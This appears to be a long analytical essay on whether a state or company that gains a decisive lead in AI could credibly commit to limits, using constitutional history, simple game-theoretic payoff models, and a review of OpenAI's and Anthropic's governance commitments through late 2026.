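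Who administers a vote can matter as much as how people vote. In 1996, about 164,000 people in Hawaii voted yes to holding a constitutional convention and 160,000 voted no. The state's supreme court held that the constitution required counting blank ballots in the total, so the question failed. Oklahoma's constitution calls for a vote on holding a convention at least every twenty years, but the legislature let 1990 and 2010 pass without one.

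In 1886 New York's voters approved a constitutional convention by about 575,000 to 31,000, but the governor and the legislature belonged to different parties and could not agree on how to choose the delegates. The convention did not meet until 1894. Its members then wrote the number of delegates, the method of electing them and the opening date into the constitution, so that a future legislature could not cause the same delay.

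### Four questions to ask

These cases suggest a short test of whether an expiry date or amendment route will bind a dominant actor.

1. **Who loses if the law lapses?** The actor should lose more than the people whose consent it needs. It should also still care about the loss once it has grown stronger, which Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt would be true of a country with far more powerful AI than its rivals.
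2. **Who can extend it?** If the actor can renew the power itself, or get the same power from another source, the date means little.
3. **Who judges the trigger?** A calendar date leaves less to argue about than a phrase like "significant non-performance", but somebody still has to count the applications or the blank ballots.
4. **Who carries out the result?** The people who do so need to be able to act without the actor's help.

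For amendment routes, the first two questions become whether the actor loses from the change and whether the actor can stop others from making it.

China's presidential term limit could not bind Xi Jinping, because his party could lift it and nobody independent of him could make him leave. Chile's plebiscite could bind Pinochet because he controlled neither the voters nor the other commanders.

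## What a first mover in AI would gain by accepting limits

A first mover in AI is a state or company that reaches much more powerful AI well before its rivals. At first it might resemble William III, who badly needed other people's money and could have lost his throne. It might later gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to get the outcomes it wants against all rivals and keep doing so. It would then be more like Xi Jinping in 2018, when nobody around him could hold him to the rules.

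A first mover in AI might accept limits to avoid an attack, to get things that others can withhold, or to protect itself in case somebody else wins. It might also do so because it fears its successors or a takeover from inside, doubts its own values, or would lose very little by sharing. Some of these incentives disappear as the lead grows, and the first mover may then have no reason to keep a promise that rests on them.

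### Avoiding an attack

Rivals who expect a first mover to use AI to conquer them have a reason to strike before it can. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies this to a race between the United States and China. A nuclear power feels fairly safe because it can retaliate, so it would see AI that could disable its missiles as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman think a state could avoid this risk only if its rivals did not realise what the AI could do, did not know about the project, or thought they might win the race themselves. They consider secrecy unlikely because the project would be so large.

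A company can provoke the same fear. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research cited by Patell and Guest.

Fear of attack gives a first mover a strong incentive to accept limits early on. Once its lead is decisive, an attack would fail, so the first mover no longer needs the promises it made to keep rivals calm. Rivals would have to attack before then, and they can foresee this. This is the problem of shifting power that Powell described.

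### Why spending money up front proves nothing

Patell and Guest analyse the problem as a game between a leader and a rival, in three stages.

1. The leader knows whether it is peaceful or aggressive, but the rival does not. The leader chooses what signal to send.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war.
3. If there is no war, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to dominate the rival.

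In an example with invented payoffs, peace is worth 0 to both sides and a preventive war is worth −50 to each. Domination is worth 100 to an aggressive leader, 0 to a peaceful one, and −200 to the rival. The rival therefore likes peace best and would rather fight than be dominated.

If the leader spends 10 up front to reassure the rival, the rival learns nothing, because both a peaceful leader and an aggressive one would spend it. A peaceful leader would pay because 10 is much less than the 50 it would lose in a war. An aggressive leader would pay because it could then avoid the war, dominate the rival and come out 90 ahead.

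A larger sacrifice does not help. A peaceful leader would give up as much as 50 to avoid war, but an aggressive one would give up as much as 150, because war would also deprive it of the chance to dominate. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive leader would deter the peaceful one first. In an ordinary crisis, by contrast, a country can show that it is serious by mobilising its army, because a country that cared less would not bear the expense. Sacrifices that the leader must make later, whatever it does, fail for the same reason as those it makes up front.

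A penalty that applies only if the leader dominates its rival is more promising, as the aggressive leader's payoffs show.

| What the leader does beforehand | Payoff if it dominates | Payoff if it refrains | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 | Dominate |
| Spends 10 up front | 90 | −10 | Dominate |
| Makes a promise that would cost it 10 in reputation to break | 90 | 0 | Dominate |
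| Arranges to forfeit 120 if it dominates | −20 | 0 | Refrain |

Spending up front lowers the leader's payoffs from domination and restraint equally, so it cannot change which one the leader chooses. The forfeit changes the choice because it is larger than the value of domination. The forfeit would also restrain either kind of leader, so the rival does not have to work out which kind it faces.

In practice, the loss of reputation is unlikely to be large enough to deter a state from breaking its promise. Voters may not punish their government for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gains from it. Other states usually respond by refusing later deals, which would hardly matter to a country that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest think reputation would count for something, since a leader might rather grow rich peacefully than rule as a tyrant, but they doubt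 it would be enough without other measures.

### Richer leaders and different leaders

Because of the power shift problem, the forfeit of 120 deters the leader only while it still cares about losing that property. If AI made the leader ten times richer and it therefore cared a tenth as much about the property, the forfeit would count as a loss of only 12, and the leader would break its commitment. To be safe, the rival would need a forfeit that grew with the leader's wealth, or one that wealth could not replace.

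The leader's promises also face the type shift problem that affected the limits Mexico's PRI accepted. An election may bring in a more aggressive government, or the prospect of domination may change the government already in office. Patell and Guest point out that no official has ever held this much power, so rivals may assume the worst about how anyone would use it.

If the rival relies on the current leader's good character but thinks there is a chance p that the leader will turn aggressive, it expects to lose 200p by waiting and 50 by attacking, so it will attack if p is above 25%. With a forfeit of 120 in place, a change of government matters only if the new one values domination at more than 120. A large enough penalty therefore deals with much of the type shift problem, but the power shift problem makes such a penalty hard to arrange. Promises based on character are easy to make, but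 a change of leader can undo them.

### Rivals who are unsure

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make credible if rivals are certain that the United States, the leader they have in mind, will gain a decisive advantage. Credible restraint might still be possible with a great deal of policy effort and some technical breakthroughs. They think it would be easier if rivals doubted that such an advantage was possible, that the United States would gain it, or that the United States would want to use it.

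Suppose the rival thinks the leader has only a 30% chance of ever gaining a decisive advantage. Even if the rival were sure that the leader was aggressive, it would expect to lose 60 by waiting. It will hold back if it puts the chance of aggression below 83%. If the leader were certain to gain the advantage, the rival would hold back only if it put that chance below 25%. Fairly weak evidence of good intentions could therefore be enough to prevent a war. A rival that expects to catch up eventually is also easier to reassure, because it needs the promise to last only until then.

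But the same doubts make an attack less likely. If the chance of a decisive advantage were below 25%, the rival would not attack even a leader it knew to be aggressive, so the leader would gain nothing by reassuring it. Fear of attack is therefore most useful as an incentive when rivals are worried enough to consider war but not so certain of the leader's victory that only an enormous penalty would reassure them.

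### Chips, money and allies

A first mover also depends on people who can refuse to help it. An AI company needs investors, skilled staff, electricity and government permits. A government that wants powerful AI needs the companies. Even the United States needs its allies, because the most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, whose factories rely on Dutch machines. All of these parties could ask for limits in return for their help, as Parliament did.

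This incentive depends on how long the first mover would take to replace what the suppliers withhold. Suppose it would lose 30 a year without the suppliers. If replacing them took five years, it would lose 150, more than domination is worth in the earlier example. If AI could do the missing staff's work and find substitutes for the missing chips within two years, the first mover would lose only 60. AI would probably replace programmers sooner than chip factories or power stations, which require physical construction. A first mover can also stockpile chips before it breaks its word, and one with a decisive advantage could take what it needed by force.

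Suppliers must also want the limits and be able to act together. An investor who expects a share of the profits from domination is in the same position as group B when the ruler offers it part of what he takes from A. One engineer who resigns in protest will change little, but a company that lost most of its engineers in a week might have to stop.

### Not knowing who will be first

Before anyone has a clear lead, rivals might agree that whoever wins will not dominate the others. With the same numbers as before, a country with a chance w of winning expects 100w − 200(1 − w) without such an agreement and 0 with it. It should prefer the agreement when w is below two-thirds, so even a moderate favourite has good reason to sign.

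This is the insurance motive, but the protection is weaker than it was for political parties, because the winner of an AI race might never be the weaker side again. Both sides have a reason to sign while they don't know who will win, but that uncertainty doesn't give the eventual winner a reason to comply.

Uncertainty does not always lead countries to cooperate, either. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between developing AI carefully and racing. It assumes that one of them will be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.

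In their model, the winner receives A and the loser receives B. If either country races, both bear a cost c, which represents the greater danger of a catastrophe. If only one of them races, the careful country still has a chance x of being first, where x is less than one half. Racing is the better choice, whatever the other country does, if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country expects to gain by racing while its rival is careful. If A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.2 and c is 10, the left side is 24, and each country has the following payoffs.

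| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country is careful | 60 | 26 |
| Country races | 74 | 50 |

Each country does better by racing, so both race and get 50 each, although they could have had 60 each if neither had raced. If c were above 24, a country would race only if it expected its rival to do so. Katzke and Futerman think this second case matches the real situation, because a race would be so dangerous for everyone.

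The formula also shows why a first mover might want to bind itself to share. If the winner shared enough to raise B from 20 to 70 while giving up almost nothing, the left side would fall to 9, and racing would no longer be the better choice against a careful rival. A threat to dominate has the opposite effect. Abraham and colleagues assume that even the loser gains something, but if B were −200, as in the example of domination, the left side would rise to 90.

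A believable promise to share would not end the race by itself, because each country would still race if it expected the other to. Each would also need to see that the other was being careful. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms in a race that could end in disaster for all of them. In the model, when firms learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped, they push development further and the risk of disaster rises.

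In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no country is certain to race regardless of what others do, and that a country that holds back makes its rivals substantially less likely to race. If so, a first mover gains from showing restraint even before there is an agreement.

Whoever is behind in an AI race may become the more dangerous party. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' choices depended on what their opponent had done and on whether they were ahead or behind. Unsafe development attracted them when it offered a chance to catch up, even at substantial risk to themselves. Their general attitude to risk did not significantly predict their choices once the experimenters took the state of the race into account. People playing a game are only a rough guide to how governments behave,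 but the finding suggests that a leader who wants its rivals to be careful should give them benefits they would lose by acting recklessly.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager modelled races for a dangerous military technology and concluded that these races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of victory. Limiting what the winner may do could reduce this danger, because a small lead would then matter less.

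### Sharing technology while the rival can still race

A leader would struggle to pay its rival to stay out of the race, because neither can trust the other to keep the deal. Suppose the rival has a 25% chance of winning now, which is high enough for the leader to offer it money every year. If the rival does no research for three years, its chance might fall to 2%. The leader would then have no reason to keep paying, and the rival can foresee this. If the rival demands all the money in advance, it can take the money and keep racing, so the leader will refuse.

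In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager propose that the leader keep sharing other discoveries with a rival that agrees not to pursue dangerous technology. Because the rival keeps learning, it can resume the race if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word. In their model, the bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power peacefully. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and can receive help with civilian nuclear technology.

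Stafford and Trager find that when being first is very valuable, a leader and its rival can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. If the gap is very small, the rival may think it can win and refuse a bargain, and if it is very large, the leader has little to fear and no reason to share. A leader who wants a bargain therefore has to make it before getting too far ahead, and then share enough to stop the gap from growing.

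The bargain protects the rival only until the leader completes the technology that the rival gave up, because after that, threatening to resume the race gives the rival little leverage. A rival that expected the leader to dominate it would be foolish to drop out in return for help with other technologies. Sharing technology can give the leader a reason to keep its word during the race, but the rival also needs assurance about what will happen afterwards.

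A leader might also share what it learns about keeping AI under control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that this would signal a wish to cooperate and avoid a race, and that other states would probably adopt a solution that one state found and shared. This signal has the same weakness as spending money up front, because an aggressive leader would also share safety methods if this kept its rivals calm. Sharing still seems worth doing, since a rival that loses control of its AI could harm the leader too.

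### Successors and takeovers at home

People inside a leading country or company may have more to fear from whoever controls the AI than from foreigners. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI powerful enough to defeat other states would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home. A race would make this worse, because the state would have to develop the AI quickly and in secret, without consulting the public. Katzke and Futerman think a successful American project would probably undermine the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

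A leader who expects to hand over power has a strong insurance motive to accept limits. In the earlier example, limits that lowered a party's payoff by 2 in office and raised it by 5 out of office were worth accepting if the party's chance of losing power was above 29%. If a successor could use AI to shut the party out permanently, the gain from limits might be 98 instead of 5, and the threshold would fall to 2%.

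But AI might also make it much harder to remove a leader. Pinochet gave way in 1988 partly because other commanders and the police would not help him. A ruler whose AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police officers and clerks would need far fewer people to obey him. If he feared a takeover, he would have reason to keep control of those systems to himself.

The incentive is therefore stronger for legislators, officials, soldiers and employees than for the person at the top. They would still fear a takeover even with a decisive lead over foreign rivals, and their fear might well grow as the lead did. But they could demand limits only while the leader still needed their work.

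### Doubt about its own values

An actor that doubts its own values could want limits even after its lead is decisive, because those doubts do not depend on what others can do to it. A mistake would also matter more by then, since it might last indefinitely. Suppose a leader thinks that imposing its plans on everyone would be worth 100, relative to holding back, if its values are right and −300 if they are wrong. It should hold back if it thinks the chance that they are wrong is above 25%.

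This works only as long as the leader stays doubtful. Success might make it more confident, and the people around it might tell it what it wants to hear. If its estimate fell from 30% to 20%, it would go ahead. Mao's aide had nobody to appeal to when Mao changed his mind, and a leader with a decisive advantage would put its own staff in the same position. That makes it even more important to give other people the power to refuse the leader early on.

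### When sharing costs very little

AI might make the leader so rich that it could afford to be generous. Suppose the leader and its rival each start with wealth of 1, and AI raises the leader's to 100. If the leader gives a tenth of that to the rival, it keeps 90 and the rival has 11. If every tenfold increase in wealth is worth the same to each of them, the leader loses about 2% of the benefit it got from AI, and the rival benefits about half as much as the leader does.

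Sharing still costs the leader little after its lead becomes decisive, and may cost even less than before. That gives the leader a reason to share, but it doesn't explain why the leader would commit to sharing when it could decide each year how much to give and stop if the recipients displeased it. The leader might also worry that a richer rival would be more dangerous. And some things, such as status or the final say over how the world is run, do not become more plentiful as wealth grows.

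A promise to share the gains from AI is probably most useful before anyone has won the race. A leader that expects to be very rich can promise its rivals a large share at little cost to itself, and rivals who believe the promise have less reason to race. They will want a promise that the leader cannot later withdraw.

### Whether a lead would ever be decisive

The outlook is less bleak if no lead can be decisive. Patell and Guest say it is not at all clear that a decisive lead is possible, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level. Suppose nuclear retaliation would do the leader 2,000 units of harm, and an attempt at domination is worth 100 units to it. The attempt makes sense only if the chance of retaliation is below 5%. A rival that could keep the chance above 5% would not have to trust the leader.

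Katzke and Futerman name two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The AI would have to produce a very rapid leap in military power, because rivals could match gradual progress or interfere with it in time. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. If either condition failed, other countries could still hurt the first mover, and most of its reasons to accept limits would last much longer.

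Governments will have to act before they know whether AI can give a first mover a decisive advantage. A rival might start a war over an advantage that was never possible, and the first mover might break its promises because it wrongly believed it had one. A first mover that is unsure how strong it will become has a further reason to accept limits, because betraying its rivals too soon could do it serious harm.

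### Acting before the lead is secure

Most of the incentives to accept limits are strongest while rivals can still attack, suppliers can still refuse and nobody knows who will win. A first mover that wants others to believe its promises should therefore make them during that period and hand over some of the benefits immediately, as in Powell's analysis of shifting power. Two other incentives, doubt about its values and how little it would lose by sharing, could last longer, but neither gives anyone else the power to enforce its promises.

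If the limits would slow its research, the leader also needs to know how much time it can spare. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes how long ago the leader was where its follower is now from how long the leader could halt and still stay ahead. These can differ because the follower learns from the leader's discoveries. A leader that is six months ahead might be able to halt for only four months if the follower could cover the same ground in that time.

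Cooperation may also become harder as powerful AI gets closer. In a second version of Abraham and colleagues' model, the countries choose again in each round, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Suppose that, until it arrives, each country earns 2 more per round when both are careful than it would by racing alone. Racing adds 14 to what a country expects from the arrival of AGI, which is the 24 from the earlier example minus the cost of 10. Being careful is then worthwhile only if the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below 12.5%. The model holds that chance constant, but if countries came to think it was rising, an agreement that suited them both at 5% could collapse at 20%.

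The United States was in a similar position in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its Baruch Plan offered to put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an unfair attempt to preserve American dominance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect, since the treaty mostly restrained other countries. But it suggests that a first mover in AI could wait too long to propose limits, even if it sincerely wanted them, because rivals may see an offer from a country already far ahead as a way to keep them behind.

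## Limits that AI companies and the US government have adopted, dropped or refused

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, both promised to limit themselves early on, when they had much less to lose by keeping their promises. Keeping some of those promises later would have meant giving up more, and the companies had to decide whether to do it.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that late development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and assist it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

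A rival that believed this would have had less reason to hurry. But OpenAI kept all the important judgements for itself, including which projects shared its values and how close they were to success. If a rival put its own chances at 60%, OpenAI could put them at 40% and keep competing. OpenAI also left the details to "case-by-case agreements", so no other company had specific terms to enforce.

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left out the Charter's promise to step aside, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer do so. OpenAI's website still carried the Charter's wording in June, so it is unclear whether the company has formally withdrawn the promise, though this hardly matters if nobody can hold the company to it. Also in April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AGI was like a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things. He proposed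 sharing the technology so that nobody had the ring, but OpenAI would still decide how much to share.

### The cap on profits

OpenAI took outside investment from 2019 but capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond the caps would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that without a cap it might try to capture unlimited value and deploy something catastrophically dangerous.

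The company replaced this arrangement in October 2025 with ordinary shares, which have no cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of them. To compare the two in a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose investors put in 10, so a cap of 100 times limits them to 1,000.

| Total paid out by the company | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
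|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 208 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 520 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 2,600 |

OpenAI's nonprofit, the Foundation, does better with shares than it would have under the cap on investors' returns if OpenAI is very successful but not dominant, and much worse if OpenAI becomes dominant. The Foundation can also get extra shares if the stock rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, which makes up part of the difference. The cap would have limited investors mainly if OpenAI became dominant, which is what worries people about a first mover, and OpenAI gave up the cap before reaching that point.

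Investors had good reason to accept the change. The people best placed to object were the nonprofit's directors and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states.

### Nonprofit control

The nonprofit's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had fired him then left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the firing. The board had the legal power to remove Altman, but it could not run the company without the staff.

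OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. It dropped that plan after talks with the two attorneys general. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general, who agreed in return not to object to a revised version. The Foundation can now appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds.

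This resembles William III's bargain with Parliament, because OpenAI badly wanted to restructure and could do so without a fight only if the attorneys general agreed. OpenAI cannot cancel the memorandum alone, and California could sue it for breaking the terms. But the attorney general's bargaining power was greatest before the restructuring went through.

The committee may also be slow to use its power. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee would have to overrule that decision. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks it would be hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". However, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety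 researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

OpenAI's mission statement had no comparable protection. The company removed the word "safely" from the statement when it restructured, according to Gioino's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026).

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, in 2021. In 2023 they gave a group of outsiders a growing say over the board. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and would eventually choose a majority of its directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

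*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the Trust can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. These are largely the people the Trust is supposed to restrain. Members of the public cannot enforce it, although it exists to protect their long-term benefit.

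Changing the Trust normally required the trustees' consent, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could do it without them. Outsiders cannot check how large it had to be because the trust agreement is not public, as the blogger loops notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). Before Anthropic listed its shares, its public charter gave stockholders no way to override the trustees, so any such power had to be in the private agreement.

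Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and by the next day the company had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Its filing with the US securities regulator, *Form S-1* (2026), sets out the new division of votes that came with the listing.

- The Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors, currently four of seven.
- A company that the seven co-founders own together has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors.
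- Employees hold a special class of stock that votes only on certain limited matters.
- Members of the public get one vote per share, but the founders can always outvote them.

Selling more stock does not dilute the voting majority held by Anthropic's founders. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their votes generally follow those of the public shareholders, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked existing shareholders to approve the founders' control.

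These arrangements protect Anthropic from investors who might want it to take more risks for profit, but they do less to limit the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The founders therefore cannot remove this limit alone, but the trustees depend on the employees refusing to help the founders. At OpenAI in 2023, the employees sided with the chief executive.

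The trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management, which they influence mainly by choosing directors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, had seen no explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The founders helped select the first trustees.

A company holds the extra votes of Anthropic's founders, and the votes lapse once fewer than three founders remain in it (Vonk 2026, *Anthropic goes public*). The founders can mostly choose when to leave, so they have more control over the timing than William had over his customs revenue, which ran out on a date Parliament had chosen. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms after the founders go, which will slow down anyone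 trying to replace it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if their abilities outpaced its safety measures. The promise did not depend on what its rivals did. The board could change the policy without anyone else's consent, after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It began to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

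This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to stop regardless of competitors is only worth something if the company keeps it when it has competitors. The argument is also weaker if one company's restraint makes its rivals less likely to race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe happens between countries.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the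 signers. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Mowshowitz finds some support for the critics in the share filing. On his reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI speed up the development of better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down unless the industry does.

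In their letter to investors, the founders leave open the option of moving more slowly for safety, even if this puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. Vonk reports that they cited a model that Anthropic first held back from wide release because it was too good at hacking. This is evidence that the company will sometimes give up revenue for safety. But Anthropic remains free to decide each time, while the 2023 promise was supposed to settle the question in advance.

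The February policy retained one conditional promise relevant to a first mover. Anthropic said it would delay development if it had a significant lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was serious. With such a lead, its complaint about rivals would no longer apply. But Anthropic itself would judge both its lead and the danger, and it could still rewrite the policy.

### The promises to the White House

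Companies have also made promises to governments that the governments could not enforce. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI and judged the leading companies' voluntary commitments to be the weakest design, although those commitments are what governs the most capable systems in practice.

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the commitments' own wording to write 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. Two team members, working separately, scored every company. They initially agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the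 whole team settled the rest.

| Company or group | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| Average of all sixteen | 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies did worst at protecting model weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy a model. They averaged 17% on this, and eleven companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with the government. Every company published what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attributed to market forces. Companies like to advertise what their products can do, so they would probably have published this information even if they hadn't promised to.

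These scores measure public evidence, but a company might protect its models well without saying how, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. Some companies also scored well on labelling AI-generated images and sound only because they made neither. The study therefore cannot establish how many promises the companies broke, or whether the promises changed what they did. The White House, which had set up no monitoring or penalties, could not easily have known either.

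### The Pentagon's refusal

In early 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and refused. When Anthropic held out, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of defence work. Within a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar protections.

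The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

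The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That ability was also Anthropic's main way of enforcing any limits, apart from refusing to supply Claude. A military will be reluctant to accept a limit that a private supplier could enforce by changing or withdrawing a system during a war.

Even a complete victory in court would only have stopped the government from punishing Anthropic for insisting on its terms. It would not have made the Pentagon accept them. Congress could impose the same limits by law, and the Pentagon could not then avoid them by changing suppliers.

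### When companies agree to slow down together

Anthropic proposes that the industry act together to avoid the problem of one company pausing alone, but US antitrust law makes that risky. Competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they sell, and customers harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

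Public statements by several executives are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, since each might hold the same view independently. A signed pact with inspections and penalties would be much stronger evidence, so the same features that would let rivals believe in a joint pause would also make it easier to attack in court. Good intentions might not be much of a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they had to restrict competitive bidding to protect public safety.

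Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause costs a company 30 if it pauses alone and 5 if its rivals pause too. The added safety is worth 2 to the company if it pauses alone and 10 if they all pause. It would therefore lose 28 by pausing alone and gain 5 by pausing with its rivals. If the joint pause also carried a one-in-ten chance of losing a lawsuit that costs 100, the gain of 5 would become an expected loss of 5.

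A law that required every company to slow down would avoid most of this risk. Regulators could also explain in advance what they would allow. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about this in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred such guidance to a formal exemption.

### What companies with rivals can tell us about a dominant one

| Limit | Who could enforce it | Could the bound party change it alone? | Position in late 2026 |
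|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival | Nobody outside OpenAI | Yes | Missing from its 2026 principles |
| OpenAI's profit cap | Nonprofit's board, attorneys general | Not if they objected | Gone |
| Nonprofit control of OpenAI | Foundation, attorneys general | No | In force, in a new form |
| Anthropic's Trust | Anthropic, long-term stockholders | Founders need the employees | In force |
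| Anthropic's promise to pause | Nobody outside Anthropic | Yes | Dropped, except for a conditional version |
| White House commitments | Nobody | Yes | Unevenly documented |
| Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon | Anthropic, by refusing to supply Claude | The Pentagon never accepted them | Refused |

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly kept the limits they could not change alone and loosened the ones they could. This fits the sceptical explanation, though there are only a few cases. The profit cap is an exception, since the attorneys general could have fought to keep it but did not.

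A dominant company might find some promises easier to keep. Anthropic says it stopped promising to pause because others would race ahead, and a company with a secure lead could not give that reason. The record so far is therefore poor evidence that a dominant company would break a promise to slow down. It might still break one, because after years of racing it may not believe its lead is secure, and its investors will still want their money back.

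The limits that have held are a worrying guide because they relied on conditions that might not apply to a dominant company. California could bargain with OpenAI because a state can sue a company and expect it to obey the judge. Because OpenAI needed its employees, they could reverse the board's 2023 decision to fire Sam Altman. A dominant company might need its staff much less, and a government that depended on it might be reluctant to sue.

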